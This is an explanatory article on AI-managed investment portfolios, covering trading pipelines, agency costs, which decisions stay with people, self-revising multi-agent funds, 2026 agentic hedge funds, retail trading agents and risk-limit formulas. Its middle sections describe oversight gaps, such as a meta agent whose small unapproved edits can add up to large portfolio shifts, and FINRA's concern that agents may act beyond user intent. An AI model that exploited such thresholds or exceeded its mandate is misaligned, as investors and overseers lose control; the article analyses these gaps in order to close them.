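# Human decisions and failure modes in AI-managed investment portfolios

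## What is an AI-managed portfolio, and who acts for whom in it?

A portfolio is a collection of investments, such as shares, bonds, cash and stakes in other funds, held by one owner or a pool of owners. In an AI-managed portfolio, software makes most of the decisions about which investments to hold, how much of each, and when to change them. The label covers software ranging from a statistical model that forecasts share prices to a team of language models with access to news and an order system. People still write the mandate, which sets out what the portfolio is for, what it may hold and how much risk it may take. A firm, called the adviser, remains legally responsible for managing the money on the investors' behalf.

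Suppose an AI chooses the holdings of an imaginary fund with $100 million in large US shares. The fund's results are compared with a benchmark, the S&P 500, which is an index of about 500 large US companies in which bigger companies count for more. The fund needs a benchmark because most shares rise and fall together. If the fund gains 10 percent in a year when the index gains 12, its investors make $10 million, but they would have made about $2 million more in a cheap fund that just held the index.

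Risk needs a number too, and the usual one is volatility: the standard deviation of returns, normally stated per year. In plain words, it is how far returns tend to stray from their average. A fund with an average return of 8 percent and a volatility of 15 percent will land somewhere between a loss of 7 percent and a gain of 23 percent in about two years out of three, if its returns follow a bell curve. (Share returns follow one only roughly. Very bad years come more often than the curve implies.)

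The adviser makes its money from fees. A management fee is a fixed percentage of the assets each year, whatever the results, so a fee of 0.5 percent on the example fund comes to $500,000. A performance fee is a share of the gains, often only of the gains above the benchmark. If that share is 10 percent and the fund beats the benchmark by two points in a year, the adviser earns another $200,000.

### One trade, from data to valuation

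Suppose the example fund holds 10,000 shares of a company at $200 each, worth $2 million, or 2 percent of the fund. Overnight the software raises the target to 3 percent. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trading system in enough detail to show what happens at each step of a change like this.

An AI-managed portfolio starts with data: prices, company accounts, headlines and economic figures, much of it from outside suppliers. In Jia and colleagues' system, the same language model gets company headlines with some price and sector information in one role, and market-wide indicators and news in another.

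The next step is to forecast, with a number, how well each share is expected to do. This number doesn't have to be a predicted percentage return. Jia and colleagues rank shares by momentum, a blend of their returns over the past one and three months, based on the old observation that recent winners have often kept winning for a while. The language model adds one score for the mood of the news about each company and another for the economy.

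A forecast doesn't determine how much of each share to buy, so a fund also needs a rule for turning forecasts into portfolio weights, the percentage of the fund in each share. The rule can be very simple. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) ranks all shares by predicted return and cuts the list into equal groups, each of which becomes a portfolio. Jia and colleagues take the top ten shares by momentum and weight them by 0.95*r* + 0.05(*c*/100)², where *r* is the share's momentum rank and *c* is a score from 0 to 100 that combines other numerical signals with the language model's reading of the news. The software then scales the results to the money available, caps each share at 25 percent and spreads any excess over the rest. It also holds up to 20 percent in cash, depending on the score for the economy. Since *c*/100 cannot exceed 1, *c* adds at most 0.05 to the sum, and the news score has a nominal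 coefficient of only 0.15 within *c*. The language model therefore has very little effect on the share weights, and people set that limit in advance.

*OpenPM* (2026) tested whether a language model does this step better than a formula. It gave five models identical analyst reports and compared each model's portfolio with an even split across the same shares. The best model, GPT-5, beat the even split in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the weakest did so in 4. But the quality of the reports mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On the largest pool of shares, four of the five models beat the even split with one set of reports, but none did with a set from a different model.

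Next, the software works out the order by comparing the target with what the fund already holds. If the target is 3 percent of a $100 million fund, or $3 million, and the fund holds $2 million, it needs to buy another $1 million, which is 5,000 shares at $200 each. Jia and colleagues' system skips very small changes and sells before it buys. A well-built system also checks the order against the fund's limits before sending it.

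Then a broker executes the order, usually with software that splits large orders into pieces to avoid pushing up the price. If the fund pays $200.10 a share on average, the extra ten cents a share costs it $500. That is a small amount for one trade, but a fund may trade thousands of times a year. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems in which language models or similar software ran the process from data through to trades, mostly in simulation, and found explicit trading costs in 47 of them. For the other 33, it is hard to know how much of the reported return would remain after those costs.

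The last step is valuation. The share closes at $202, so the fund's 15,000 shares are worth $3.03 million. Software adds up all the holdings and subtracts what the fund owes. Investors see that total on their statements, and the adviser bases its fees on it. Listed shares have a public price, but somebody has to estimate the price of assets that rarely trade. The new holdings then become the starting point for the next run and can influence it. In a later version of Jia and colleagues' system, for example, a share must rank in the top ten to enter the portfolio but stays in as long as it ranks in the top fifteen.

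That system's results show why such work needs careful reading. From 11 March to 28 August 2026, its paper account, which held simulated money, gained 34.5 percent, against 14.4 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Its largest fall from a peak was 26.8 percent, against 6.3 percent for the fund. For the whole period, the system ran on the fixed rules it uses when the language model gives no usable answer, so its returns are not evidence about language models. In a later replay of the period with the model switched on, letting the model set the cash level returned about as much as holding 5 percent in cash every day.

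### Three kinds of system

The simplest AI-managed portfolio is an account at a robo-adviser, though the term "AI" fits it least well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates many of these firms, describes how they usually work in its *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers. The client fills in an online questionnaire about goals, income, time horizon and tolerance for risk. The software matches the answers to a portfolio, in some cases one of several that the firm drew up beforehand, often out of exchange-traded funds (funds that trade on an exchange like a share). It then rebalances the portfolio, buying and selling to restore the set proportions when prices have moved them. The typical robo-adviser makes no forecast about any particular company, and its advice doesn't account for credit card debt if the questionnaire doesn't ask about it.

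In a quantitative fund that trades on machine-learning forecasts, by contrast, researchers train a model on large sets of company and market data to predict returns, and the fund's weights depend on those predictions. People choose the data, models and settings but rarely pick individual shares. A share's true expected return can't be observed, even afterwards, and any error in the estimate carries through to the weights. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for uncertainty in the forecasts by widening the range of plausible values for a fund's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility.

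In the newest kind of AI-managed portfolio, language-model agents run the fund. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as data feeds and order systems, to carry out a task in several steps. Xia and colleagues explain that older models only produce a prediction, while an agent takes in information, keeps a memory of past decisions, reasons about what to do, acts, and receives the outcome as new information.

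*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes the most elaborate published design, in which 44 agents decide how to divide money among 18 asset classes, such as US small companies, long-term government bonds and gold. One agent classifies the state of the economy. Others estimate the return and risk of each asset class, and another estimates how the classes move together. Twenty-one agents then each build a portfolio by a different method, review the work of two others and vote. A final agent, acting as chief investment officer, combines the proposals and writes a memo that a board of trustees can read, challenge and approve. People write the investment policy statement (IPS), which records the institution's objectives, permitted assets and risk tolerance, and the agents have to work within it.

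Ang and colleagues show one run, from March 2026, and say it is not evidence of outperformance. They also can't test the design properly on past data, because language models are trained on text that already contains what markets did. All three authors co-founded Altbridge, which is a reason to treat their claims about the design's advantages with some care.

Real firms mix these kinds. According to the CFA Institute blog post *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), the quantitative equity unit of Man Group, a large hedge fund manager, uses a system of agents called AlphaGPT to come up with trading ideas, write the code for them and test them on past data. This is the second kind of fund, but it uses language-model agents for research. A few funds launched in 2025 and 2026 go further and let agents choose the holdings.

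Full automation still looks like the exception, though the figures are getting old. CFA Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Will Clarify What Asset Managers Are Paid For* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that three-quarters of responding UK financial firms used AI, but only 2 percent of the reported uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Full automation is more common in research prototypes, but still a minority. *From Prediction to Action* (2026) cites a review of 143 studies in which 16 percent of the trading applications automated the whole process.

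### The chain of delegation

Suppose a pension plan has invested its members' savings in the example fund. The members rely on the plan's trustees, who choose the fund and monitor it. The trustees rely on the adviser. The adviser relies on a broker to carry out the trades and on a model developer, usually an employee, to build the forecasting system and set its parameters. The developer relies on outside vendors for data and perhaps for the language model itself. A robo-adviser's client deals with the firm directly, so that chain is one or two links shorter.

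Economists typically analyse each of these links as an agency relationship. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define this as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. The word "agent" can cause confusion, because here it means a person or firm with a contract, while a language-model agent is software. The principal-agent problem is the conflict that arises when the agent has interests of their own and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Jensen and Meckling divide its cost into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the remaining loss because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. They add that the problem occurs at every level of an organisation,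 so it makes sense to examine the whole chain and not just the fund and its investors.

A performance fee can reward an adviser for taking risks that don't benefit the investors. Suppose the adviser of a $100 million fund earns 10 percent of any lead over the benchmark and pays nothing when the fund falls behind. If the adviser places a bet that is equally likely to put the fund four points ahead or four points behind, the investors' expected gain before fees is zero. The adviser's expected fee is $200,000, a 50 percent chance of earning 10 percent of $4 million, and the investors pay it. *Delegated Portfolio Management* (Stracca, 2006) surveys the theory of such contracts, including what happens when the manager's own losses are limited. A fee that also falls when the fund underperforms removes this one-sided payoff, but it can affect market prices. *Equilibrium Prices in the Presence of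 Delegated Portfolio Management* (Cuoco and Kaniel) presents a model in which symmetric fees distort managers' holdings enough to raise the prices of the assets in the benchmark.

Developers, vendors and brokers further down the chain have their own interests. A developer whose bonus depends on a model's results has a reason to make them look good. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) concerns an alleged case at the investment firm Two Sigma. A vendor sells the same language model to thousands of customers and updates it when that suits the vendor. A broker paid per trade earns more when the fund trades more, and a robo-adviser may send its orders to a broker in the same corporate group.

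### Where the software stands

The software does work that human agents used to do, but it is not a party to any of these contracts. Jensen and Meckling's argument depends on an agent with something to gain, and a forecasting model has no bonus, career or personal ties to a broker. If a fund replaces a human stock picker with a model, it therefore removes one set of private interests from the chain, including the wish to hold what other managers hold to avoid being fired for losses they didn't share. This is a real advantage, and critics of automated investing could acknowledge it more often.

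The software reflects the choices of the people who built and configured it. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) deliberately makes this visible by giving two language-model agents the same economic data and the same limited job, which is to tilt a portfolio of funds. One is instructed to think like an economist who puts fighting inflation first, and the other like one who favours growth and low interest rates. Because both have the same information, any difference between their tilts comes from the instruction, apart from the randomness in a language model's answers. An adviser could write such an instruction out of honest conviction, but it could also fill the list of permitted funds with its own products, and the software would apply that list to every client.

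*When AI Trades*, the CFA Institute post, concludes that the decision that matters is now the design of the system rather than the trade. That seems right, as long as design includes changes made after launch. Jia and colleagues changed their trading rules during the months they report on. Earlier versions allowed the account to borrow, later ones sold all of an unwanted holding instead of part of it, and the last added a guard on the cash budget. Each change was an investment decision made by people, even though no person picked a share.

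Software has no interests of its own by default, but an optimiser given a badly chosen target can still lose the client money without anyone gaining from it. Language models also have leanings from the vendor's training that the adviser did not choose and may not notice. In Ang and colleagues' March 2026 run, the agent for US growth shares started from a blended forecast of 8.2 percent a year and lowered it to 6.2 percent. The researchers interpret this as sensible caution about expensive shares, and say it emerged without anyone coding it in. But they acknowledge that the agents may simply lean pessimistic, and that they have no clean way to tell which explanation is right.

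## Which decisions stay with people?

Even when software picks every share, people make at least nine kinds of decision over the life of a fund. The table shows who would typically make each one for the imaginary fund with $100 million in US shares, though titles and timetables differ between firms.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and permitted assets | The adviser for a fund open to many investors; trustees for an institution's own portfolio | At launch, then at a yearly review |
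| Data sources | Head of research | At launch and whenever a supplier changes |
| Model approval | A committee, or a senior researcher who did not build the model | Before each model goes live |
| Capital for each model | Chief investment officer | Monthly or quarterly |
| Trade approval | Portfolio manager, if anyone | Daily, or never |
| Model changes | Developers, with sign-off for larger changes | Weekly or more often |
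| Intervention | Chief investment officer or risk manager | Rarely, usually when markets are falling |
| Shutdown | The adviser or the fund's board | Once |
| What to tell investors | The adviser's managers and compliance staff | At launch, then with every report |

A mistake in the objective is the hardest to catch, because every later check compares the portfolio with the objective. Suppose a pension plan has to pay out $8 million next year, but its trustees permit private loans that take two years to sell. The software can fill the portfolio with these loans without breaking any rule, and nobody notices until the pensions are due.

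A bad data source causes harm before the fund trades. Some suppliers of company accounts replace the profit a company first reported with a later, corrected figure. A model trained on the corrected figures has learned from numbers that no investor had at the time, so its backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past data, will look better than its live results.

A flattering backtest can mislead whoever approves the model, even when the data are sound. If a developer tries 100 worthless strategies, about five will pass a statistical test that a worthless strategy passes one time in twenty. A committee that sees only the best of those five has no way of knowing it was picked from 100 unless it asks how many strategies the developer tried.

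Next, someone has to decide how much money each model gets. Suppose the chief investment officer splits the $100 million evenly between two models, each with a volatility of 15 percent. If the models' returns are uncorrelated, the fund's volatility is 15/√2, or about 10.6 percent. If both models rely on the same pattern, the fund's volatility is the full 15 percent, although its managers think they have made two separate bets.

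A bad trade usually costs a fund less than a bad change to its model, which can affect every later trade. If a manager approves a purchase worth 1 percent of a $100 million fund and the share then falls by a fifth, the fund loses 0.2 percent, or $200,000. Developers can make a bad model change without touching the code if they edit a parameter, which is a stored number that affects the model's output. The alleged fraud at Two Sigma involved changes of this kind.

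People can also override the model by blocking, changing or reversing its decisions. Suppose the example fund falls 10 percent, to $90 million, and the adviser sells half the shares. If the market then rises 10 percent before the adviser buys back, the fund misses a $4.5 million gain. If the market falls another 10 percent instead, the sale avoids a $4.5 million loss. An override therefore also relies on a forecast, and the person making it can be as wrong as the model.

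After the software is switched off, the fund still holds shares whose prices move, so somebody has to decide how fast to sell them. Selling everything in a day at prices 1 percent worse would cost investors $1 million, while selling over several weeks would leave them exposed to market changes.

What the adviser tells investors affects who invests and what they think to ask, though it doesn't directly affect the holdings. For example, a trustee who hears that a person approves every trade may not ask who approves the models.

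### Five levels of human control

Some of these decisions affect only one trade, while others affect thousands. *A framework for understanding automation in terms of levels of human control* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2017) sorts automated systems along similar lines into five levels: direct, augmented, parametric, goal-oriented and mission-capable control. At each successive level, the person gives broader instructions and the machine fills in more of the detail.

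Ang and colleagues apply the framework, which comes from systems engineering, to investing and give examples for three of its levels. Under direct control, a person chooses how to forecast each asset class's return. Under parametric control, the person chooses which portfolio construction methods to run and sets bounds on their parameters. Under goal-oriented control, the person writes the investment policy statement (IPS) and agents do the rest.

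They give no example of augmented control, but it would fit an analyst who picks every holding while software points out risks and suggests corrections. Under mission-capable control, the instructions would have to be broader than an investment policy statement. Trustees might tell a system only to make sure members get their pensions for the next 40 years, and leave it to work out the permitted assets and risk limits. None of the funds described below claims to do this.

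Ang and colleagues point out that an institution can move their pipeline to a higher or lower level by editing the IPS. For example, it can give the agents less discretion by requiring a minimum holding in some asset classes or by lowering the ceiling on tracking error, which is the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and its benchmark's.

In *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2020) suggest that people need to pay less attention as their control becomes coarser. This is convenient for an investment committee that meets four times a year, but the committee is then likely to know less about what happens between meetings.

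The five levels are less useful for judging whether a person can reject the machine's output. A firm can give its agents only broad goals and still have someone approve each order, or specify its models down to the last parameter and let every order go out without review. For a fund, it makes sense to ask both how detailed the instructions are and who can reject the output.

### Inside the 44-agent pipeline

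Ang and colleagues' 44-agent pipeline is an example of goal-oriented control. Its agents include forecasters, portfolio builders, a chief investment officer, a chief risk officer and a "meta agent" that revises the others.

Each agent has a job description in ordinary English, which the language model reads on every run. The agent also has shared reference files called skills, a fixed output format, and scripts that do all the calculations. The language model interprets the numbers, chooses between methods and writes up its reasons.

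The agent for the economy runs first, scoring growth, inflation, monetary policy and financial conditions. It uses the scores to classify the economy as in expansion, late in the cycle, in recession or in recovery. Each equity agent then estimates its asset class's return by six methods and adds a seventh estimate that blends them. The language model, acting as a judge, picks one of these estimates or mixes them, and its answer must lie between the lowest and the highest.

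People influence that judgement through the rules they write in the judge's skill file. One rule is to lean towards valuation-based methods when shares cost more than 30 times earnings, and another is to lean that way late in the economic cycle. Both conditions applied to US growth shares in March 2026, when the agent cut its forecast for them. The language model determined the size of the cut. Ang and colleagues say nobody coded in its direction, but the direction follows from these two rules.

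The return estimates go to the 21 portfolio builders. Nineteen use established methods, ranging from an equal split across all assets to several kinds of optimisation. One searches the research literature for a method that isn't on the list yet. The last one runs after the others and builds a portfolio as different as possible from their average, as long as its Sharpe ratio is at least 75 percent of the best available.

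The chief risk officer agent writes a risk report on each of the 21 portfolios. Every builder reviews two other portfolios, one that uses a similar approach and one that doesn't, for a total of 42 reviews. Each builder then votes, giving five, four, three, two and one points to its top five choices and taking two points from its last choice. It can't vote for itself. The system combines the votes with numerical measures such as past Sharpe ratio and compliance with the investment policy statement (IPS). The five highest-ranked builders, which must come from at least three families of methods, revise their proposals in response to the reviews.

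The CIO agent makes the final recommendation, and the vote doesn't bind it. It can choose one portfolio or combine them in seven ways, and in March 2026 it gave the largest weight to a method that had come 19th of 21. Ang and colleagues defend this by describing the vote as a way to find errors and bring out disagreement. They add that the CIO agent preferred methods close to the group's average because return forecasts were unusually uncertain. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves a trustee unable to tell from the vote what the fund will hold.

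No person takes part in any of these steps. At the end, the committee must approve or reject the recommendation based on a board memo written for readers without technical training. The memo describes the recommended portfolio and compares its expected performance with that of a standard mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. It also covers the view of the economy, the largest positions, changes since the last review and the main risks. It includes a rebalancing plan and a statement on compliance with the IPS, including any targets the portfolio misses.

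In the usual process, as Ang and colleagues describe it, a committee already reviews a single recommended portfolio, typically every three or six months, without having done the analysis itself. But it can question the staff who did, and they would normally have spent hours on each asset class. In the pipeline, the CIO agent that chose the portfolio also writes the memo making the case for it, so a committee that reads only the memo relies on that agent's account of its own decision. The committee can also read the full record of reviews and votes if it has time. Ang and colleagues see a risk that committees will approve the memo without scrutiny, and suggest requiring them to record a response to each departure from the IPS.

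### When the agents rewrite themselves

After each rebalancing, the meta agent compares the other agents' forecasts over the past three years with what happened, looks for methods that keep making the same kind of error, and tests possible fixes. It then rewrites the relevant files, which can include the English instructions as well as the Python code. For example, it might give less weight to a method whose forecasts have been too optimistic late in the economic cycle.

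A person must approve changes above a "materiality threshold", and the system makes smaller ones by itself. It logs every change with the evidence and reasoning behind it. The meta agent can edit only a declared set of files, which does not include the investment policy statement (IPS) or the instructions for complying with it.

Ang and colleagues do not say who sets the threshold or how to measure materiality. They write only that the human role shifts to reviewing the log and setting the constraints on self-improvement. This gap matters because whoever sets the threshold decides how many of the other decisions a person will see.

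An edit's effect on the portfolio is a better measure of its importance than the amount of text changed, because changing one digit can matter more than rewriting a page. An institution could require approval for any edit that would move an asset class's weight by more than one percentage point. To apply that rule, someone has to run the pipeline with and without the edit and compare the results. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, they need to run each version enough times to separate the edit's effect from that variation.

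Even a well-measured threshold can let a large change through in small steps. Suppose the meta agent makes one edit every quarter, and each raises the weight of US shares by 0.8 points. None of the edits needs approval, but after two years the fund has moved 6.4 points, or $6.4 million on $100 million. The edits could easily all go in the same direction, because each review uses mostly the same evidence as the last. A three-year window that moves forward by one quarter keeps eleven of its twelve quarters. If shares have done well for three years, cautious forecasts will look wrong at every review, and the meta agent has a reason to trim them each time. The obvious remedy is a second threshold for the total change since a person last approved the system.

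The developers know the system best, but they have a reason to set these thresholds high, because low ones create work for them and slow them down. The adviser has a similar interest, particularly if its selling point is a small staff. Trustees have the strongest reason to want a say, though few could judge what a change to a prompt will do. It would be sensible for trustees to approve a threshold stated in terms of the portfolio's weights, and for risk staff who don't report to the developers to do the measuring. Putting the threshold in the IPS would also prevent the meta agent from changing it.

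An outside vendor can update or withdraw a language model, and the same prompt may then produce different results. Ang and colleagues fix the model version within each review cycle, which delays the problem until someone chooses the next version. That choice can change every agent's behaviour even if no one edits the agents' files, so it should need human approval whatever the threshold is.

### What the funds of 2026 leave to people

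Several firms have announced or started funds in which agents do most of the work. Almost all public information about these funds comes from the firms themselves and people close to them.

Poesis, a ten-person firm in California, leaves the most decisions to people. Its founders are Alex Popa, a former portfolio manager at Capital Group, and Charles Elkan, who led machine learning at Goldman Sachs. According to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026), which draws partly on a Bloomberg report, AI agents do the research, propose trades and help with timing. Popa and his team set the risk framework and approve every trade before it is placed. The strategy has traded the founders' money since August 2026, and the firm plans to admit outside investors in early 2027.

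Approving every trade takes little work in this case, because the strategy holds 80 to 100 large US companies for about three years each. With 90 companies, it replaces about 30 a year, which takes 30 sales and 30 purchases, or slightly more than one trade a week. Adjusting positions and hedging against market falls will add trades, but a small team could still review each one properly.

Poesis has also let teams of agents run two strategies with full autonomy for a week, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet summarising Bloomberg. One was a long-term strategy in the style of Warren Buffett, and the other was a fast strategy that balanced bets on rising and falling shares to cancel out market movements. Both reportedly stayed within their mandates.

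This is weak evidence that the agents can be left alone. A week has five trading days, and a long-term strategy may require no trades on most of them after the initial purchases. The agents also could not have left their mandates if software blocked any order that would have broken a limit. The Insider's account doesn't cover how the firm enforced the mandates, and it gives no returns for the trial.

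Magnetar Capital, an $18 billion hedge fund firm, plans a fund in which hundreds of AI agents replace the usual team of analysts. Parmar (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *How One Hedge Fund Is Replacing Human Analysts With AI Bots* that people will make the final decision on any trade. The information came from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Magnetar declined to comment.

Parmar's article also describes a plan that is hard to reconcile with that promise. Most of the fund will buy and hold shares, but a smaller part will try to find market signals milliseconds faster than competitors. Nobody can read and approve an order that quickly, so if that part of the fund trades on its lead, people can only decide on the rules in advance. Hedgeweek's *Magnetar to launch AI powered hedge fund with bots replacing analyst teams* summarises the Bloomberg report but also makes human managers responsible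 for executing the trades, which is not in Parmar's article.

Abundance, a hedge fund founded by Instacart co-founder Apoorva Mehta, leaves the fewest decisions to people. News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes thousands of AI agents that find ideas, pick shares to bet on or against, size each bet and execute the trades. Mehta said in an interview that AI alone already runs some of the firm's stock-picking strategies, and that others in preparation will have some human involvement for now.

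"AI alone" describes fewer of the decisions at Abundance than it seems to. The firm's team of ten includes researchers and engineers who build and maintain the models. They presumably decide which models go live, how much money each gets and when to change them. They no longer approve individual trades. The firm mostly trades its own capital, so its owners would bear most of any losses. Mehta also said that the fund had beaten several indexes but wouldn't name them, so nobody can check the claim. With hundreds of indexes to choose from, most funds could truthfully say the same.

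In Lumenai Investments' press release, *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026), an executive at its partner firm describes the agents as "decision-makers", with people concentrating on governance, risk supervision and strategy. But the disclosures at the bottom explain that "autonomous" agents work within predefined objectives and constraints, that the word doesn't imply unsupervised investment decisions, and that human managers keep ultimate responsibility for oversight. Lumenai says it believes its fund is the first, and asks readers not to treat that claim as verified.

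The disclosures are probably the better guide, since lawyers write them with a possible dispute in mind. But they don't specify whether supervising the agents means reading a weekly risk report or being able to stop an order within seconds. Lumenai expected to start trading around 1 June 2026 and Magnetar later that year, but no news report has yet confirmed that either fund is running.

These accounts discuss at length who approves trades, where a single mistake usually costs least. None explains who must approve a change to the agents' instructions, or what loss would lead the firm to shut down a strategy. An investor considering one of these funds would learn more from those two answers than from another assurance that a human is involved.

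### Private investors with their own agents

A private investor who lets an agent trade has to make nearly all of the nine decisions alone. In May 2026 Robinhood, a US broker, began letting customers connect agents such as Anthropic's Claude to a separate account. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the agent can see the account's balance, positions and order history, and can buy and sell shares without asking. Customers are responsible for every trade, including those they did not see in advance.

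Robinhood made a few of the decisions for its customers. It limited the first version to shares, with options and cryptocurrency to follow. The agent can use only the money that the customer has moved into a separate account. The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* also lists an option to preview orders, a notification for each trade, and a way to disconnect the agent at any time.

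The separate account is probably the most useful of these protections because it limits losses even when nobody is watching. A customer who moves $3,000 into it and buys shares without borrowing can lose at most $3,000. A notification arrives after the trade, and the disconnect button helps only if the customer sees the problem in time. Robinhood warns that strategies run by AI can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

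Some customers already have something like a small fund. A Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times describes Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father who has named the Claude agents on his laptop. Alex looks for promising investments, Sarah checks the open positions before the market closes, and Elena writes a weekly performance report. Edsman says his agents are doing better than most of the accounts he runs himself. Dean Ahrens, 19, said his agent had turned $3,000 into $8,000 within a few months by trading options.

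Neither result is good evidence of what agents can do for other people. Ahrens mentioned one trade that returned more than 500 percent. If he had put $600 into it, it alone would account for at least $3,000 of his $5,000 gain. People who have lost money this way are less likely to tell a newspaper about it. The same report cites a working paper in which language models asked for a general investment strategy recommended narrow portfolios of expensive, much-discussed shares. The portfolios did no better than passive benchmarks.

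Use of trading agents could grow quickly. The US chief executive of Moomoo, another broker, estimated that they might account for about 20 percent of its trading volume by the end of 2026, though he has an obvious interest in agents catching on. In September, Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood was offering new agents to millions of users, with a choice between OpenAI and Anthropic models. For these customers, approving a model means choosing between two companies, and few will be able to test which one's model trades better.

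FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers have also questioned the SEC about the risks to investors. FINRA's second concern is hard for private investors to address because they have often barely written down what they intended. The Decoder mentions, for example, telling an agent to buy more shares whenever prices drop. An instruction like this may be the only one the agent gets, and it doesn't specify how far prices have to drop, how much to buy, or when to stop.

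## How are a mandate and its risk limits turned into rules a machine can follow?

An instruction to buy more whenever prices drop is too vague for software to follow safely, and a large institution's mandate can be too. Trustees might write that their fund should "take moderate risk and avoid large losses". Somebody, quite possibly a developer the trustees have never met, then has to decide how to measure risk, where to set the limit, and what the software should do when the portfolio reaches it.

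### Five common limits

The simplest limit caps the size of each position. A holding's weight is its market value divided by the fund's net assets, which are everything the fund owns minus everything it owes:

*wᵢ* = *Vᵢ* / *N* ≤ 10%

With $100 million in net assets, the example fund can hold up to $10 million of any one share.

A leverage limit caps the total size of the positions relative to net assets:

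*L* = (|*V₁*| + |*V₂*| + … + |*Vₙ*|) / *N*

The vertical bars mean that a bet on a falling price counts as a positive amount. If the example fund borrows $30 million to buy more shares, it has $130 million in shares and $100 million in net assets, so *L* is 1.3. A 10 percent fall in the price of those shares then costs the fund $13 million.

Fund managers call this measure gross exposure. Net exposure subtracts the bets on falling prices instead of adding them. A fund with $100 million in capital, $130 million in shares and $30 million in bets against other shares has a gross exposure of 160 percent but a net exposure of 100 percent. If the mandate forbids "leverage" without defining it, this portfolio breaks the rule when leverage is measured by gross exposure but not when it is measured by net exposure.

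A tracking error limit caps how far the fund's return is likely to stray from its benchmark's:

TE = √((*w* − *b*)′*S*(*w* − *b*))

Here *w* is the list of the fund's weights and *b* is the list of the benchmark's. *S* is the covariance matrix, a table of each share's variance (its volatility squared) and each pair's covariance, which is high when the two shares tend to move together. The formula calculates the combined risk of the gaps between the fund's weights and the benchmark's, allowing for gaps that partly cancel out.

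Suppose the example fund copies the index except that it holds 3 points more of one share and 3 points less of another. Both shares have a volatility of 30 percent, and their correlation is 0.5. The sum inside the root is 0.03² × 0.09 + 0.03² × 0.09 − 2 × 0.03² × 0.045 = 0.000081, so the tracking error is 0.9 percent. If the two shares have the same expected return, the fund should finish within 0.9 points of the index in about two years out of three. If the shares were uncorrelated, the tracking error would be about 1.3 percent.

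Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that the fund should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. For returns that follow a bell curve with an average close to zero, the formula is:

VaR = *z* × *σ* × √*t* × *N*

The number *z* depends on the probability and is 2.326 for a 1 percent chance, *σ* is the annual volatility, and *t* is the period as a fraction of a year. If the example fund has an annual volatility of 16 percent and a year has 252 trading days, its daily volatility is 16%/√252, or about 1.01 percent. Multiplying that by 2.326 and by $100 million gives a one-day 99 percent VaR of about $2.3 million. The fund should lose more than that on two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more, and the bell curve is only an approximation.

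Drawdown is the fund's fall from its peak as a fraction of that peak, (*M* − *V*)/*M*, where *M* is the highest past value and *V* is the current value. If the example fund grows to $120 million and then falls to $90 million, its drawdown is 25 percent, and it must gain 33 percent to return to the peak.

The software needs only current and past values to check position size, leverage and drawdown. Tracking error and VaR also depend on a forecast of how prices will move. If one analyst estimates *S* from the past year and another from the past ten, the same portfolio could break a 6 percent tracking error limit on one estimate but not the other. It therefore makes sense for the mandate to name who estimates *S* and from what data.

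### A legal limit on VaR

SEC Rule 18f-4 sets a legal limit on a fund's VaR. Sidley Austin's *A Divided SEC Finally Adopts Sweeping Rule Governing Fund Use of Derivatives* explains that the 2020 rule applies to mutual funds, exchange-traded funds and closed-end funds that make more than limited use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The rule, listed in the eCFR as *§ 270.18f-4 Exemption from the requirements of section 18 and section 61*, exempts funds that meet its conditions from older restrictions on debt-like obligations.

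The rule has two tests. Under the relative test, a mutual fund's VaR may be at most 200 percent of the VaR of a reference portfolio, usually an index. Under the absolute test, it may be at most 20 percent of net assets. For closed-end funds, the limits are generally 250 and 25 percent. The absolute test applies only when the fund's derivatives risk manager reasonably concludes that no reference portfolio is appropriate, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts New Regulatory Framework for Use of Derivatives by Registered Funds*. A fund also generally can't use an index that it or its adviser asked someone to create.

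The rule measures VaR at 99 percent confidence over 20 trading days. For the example fund, that is the one-day figure times √20, or about $10.5 million, which is 10.5 percent of net assets and roughly half the absolute limit. On the same assumptions, a fund with annual volatility of about 30 percent would reach the 20 percent limit.

The two tests give very different results in a crisis. If market volatility rises to 40 percent, a plain index fund with no borrowing has a 20-day VaR of about 26 percent, above the absolute limit. The fund still easily passes the relative test because the index's VaR has risen too. The relative test therefore limits leverage more directly, but it also allows a fund's expected losses to grow as long as the market's do.

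According to the data company FactSet, Rule 18f-4 requires a fund to check its VaR at least daily and return to compliance promptly after a breach. The fund must also compare its VaR figures with actual results at least weekly, which should reveal a model that understates risk. The rule doesn't require software to block an order.

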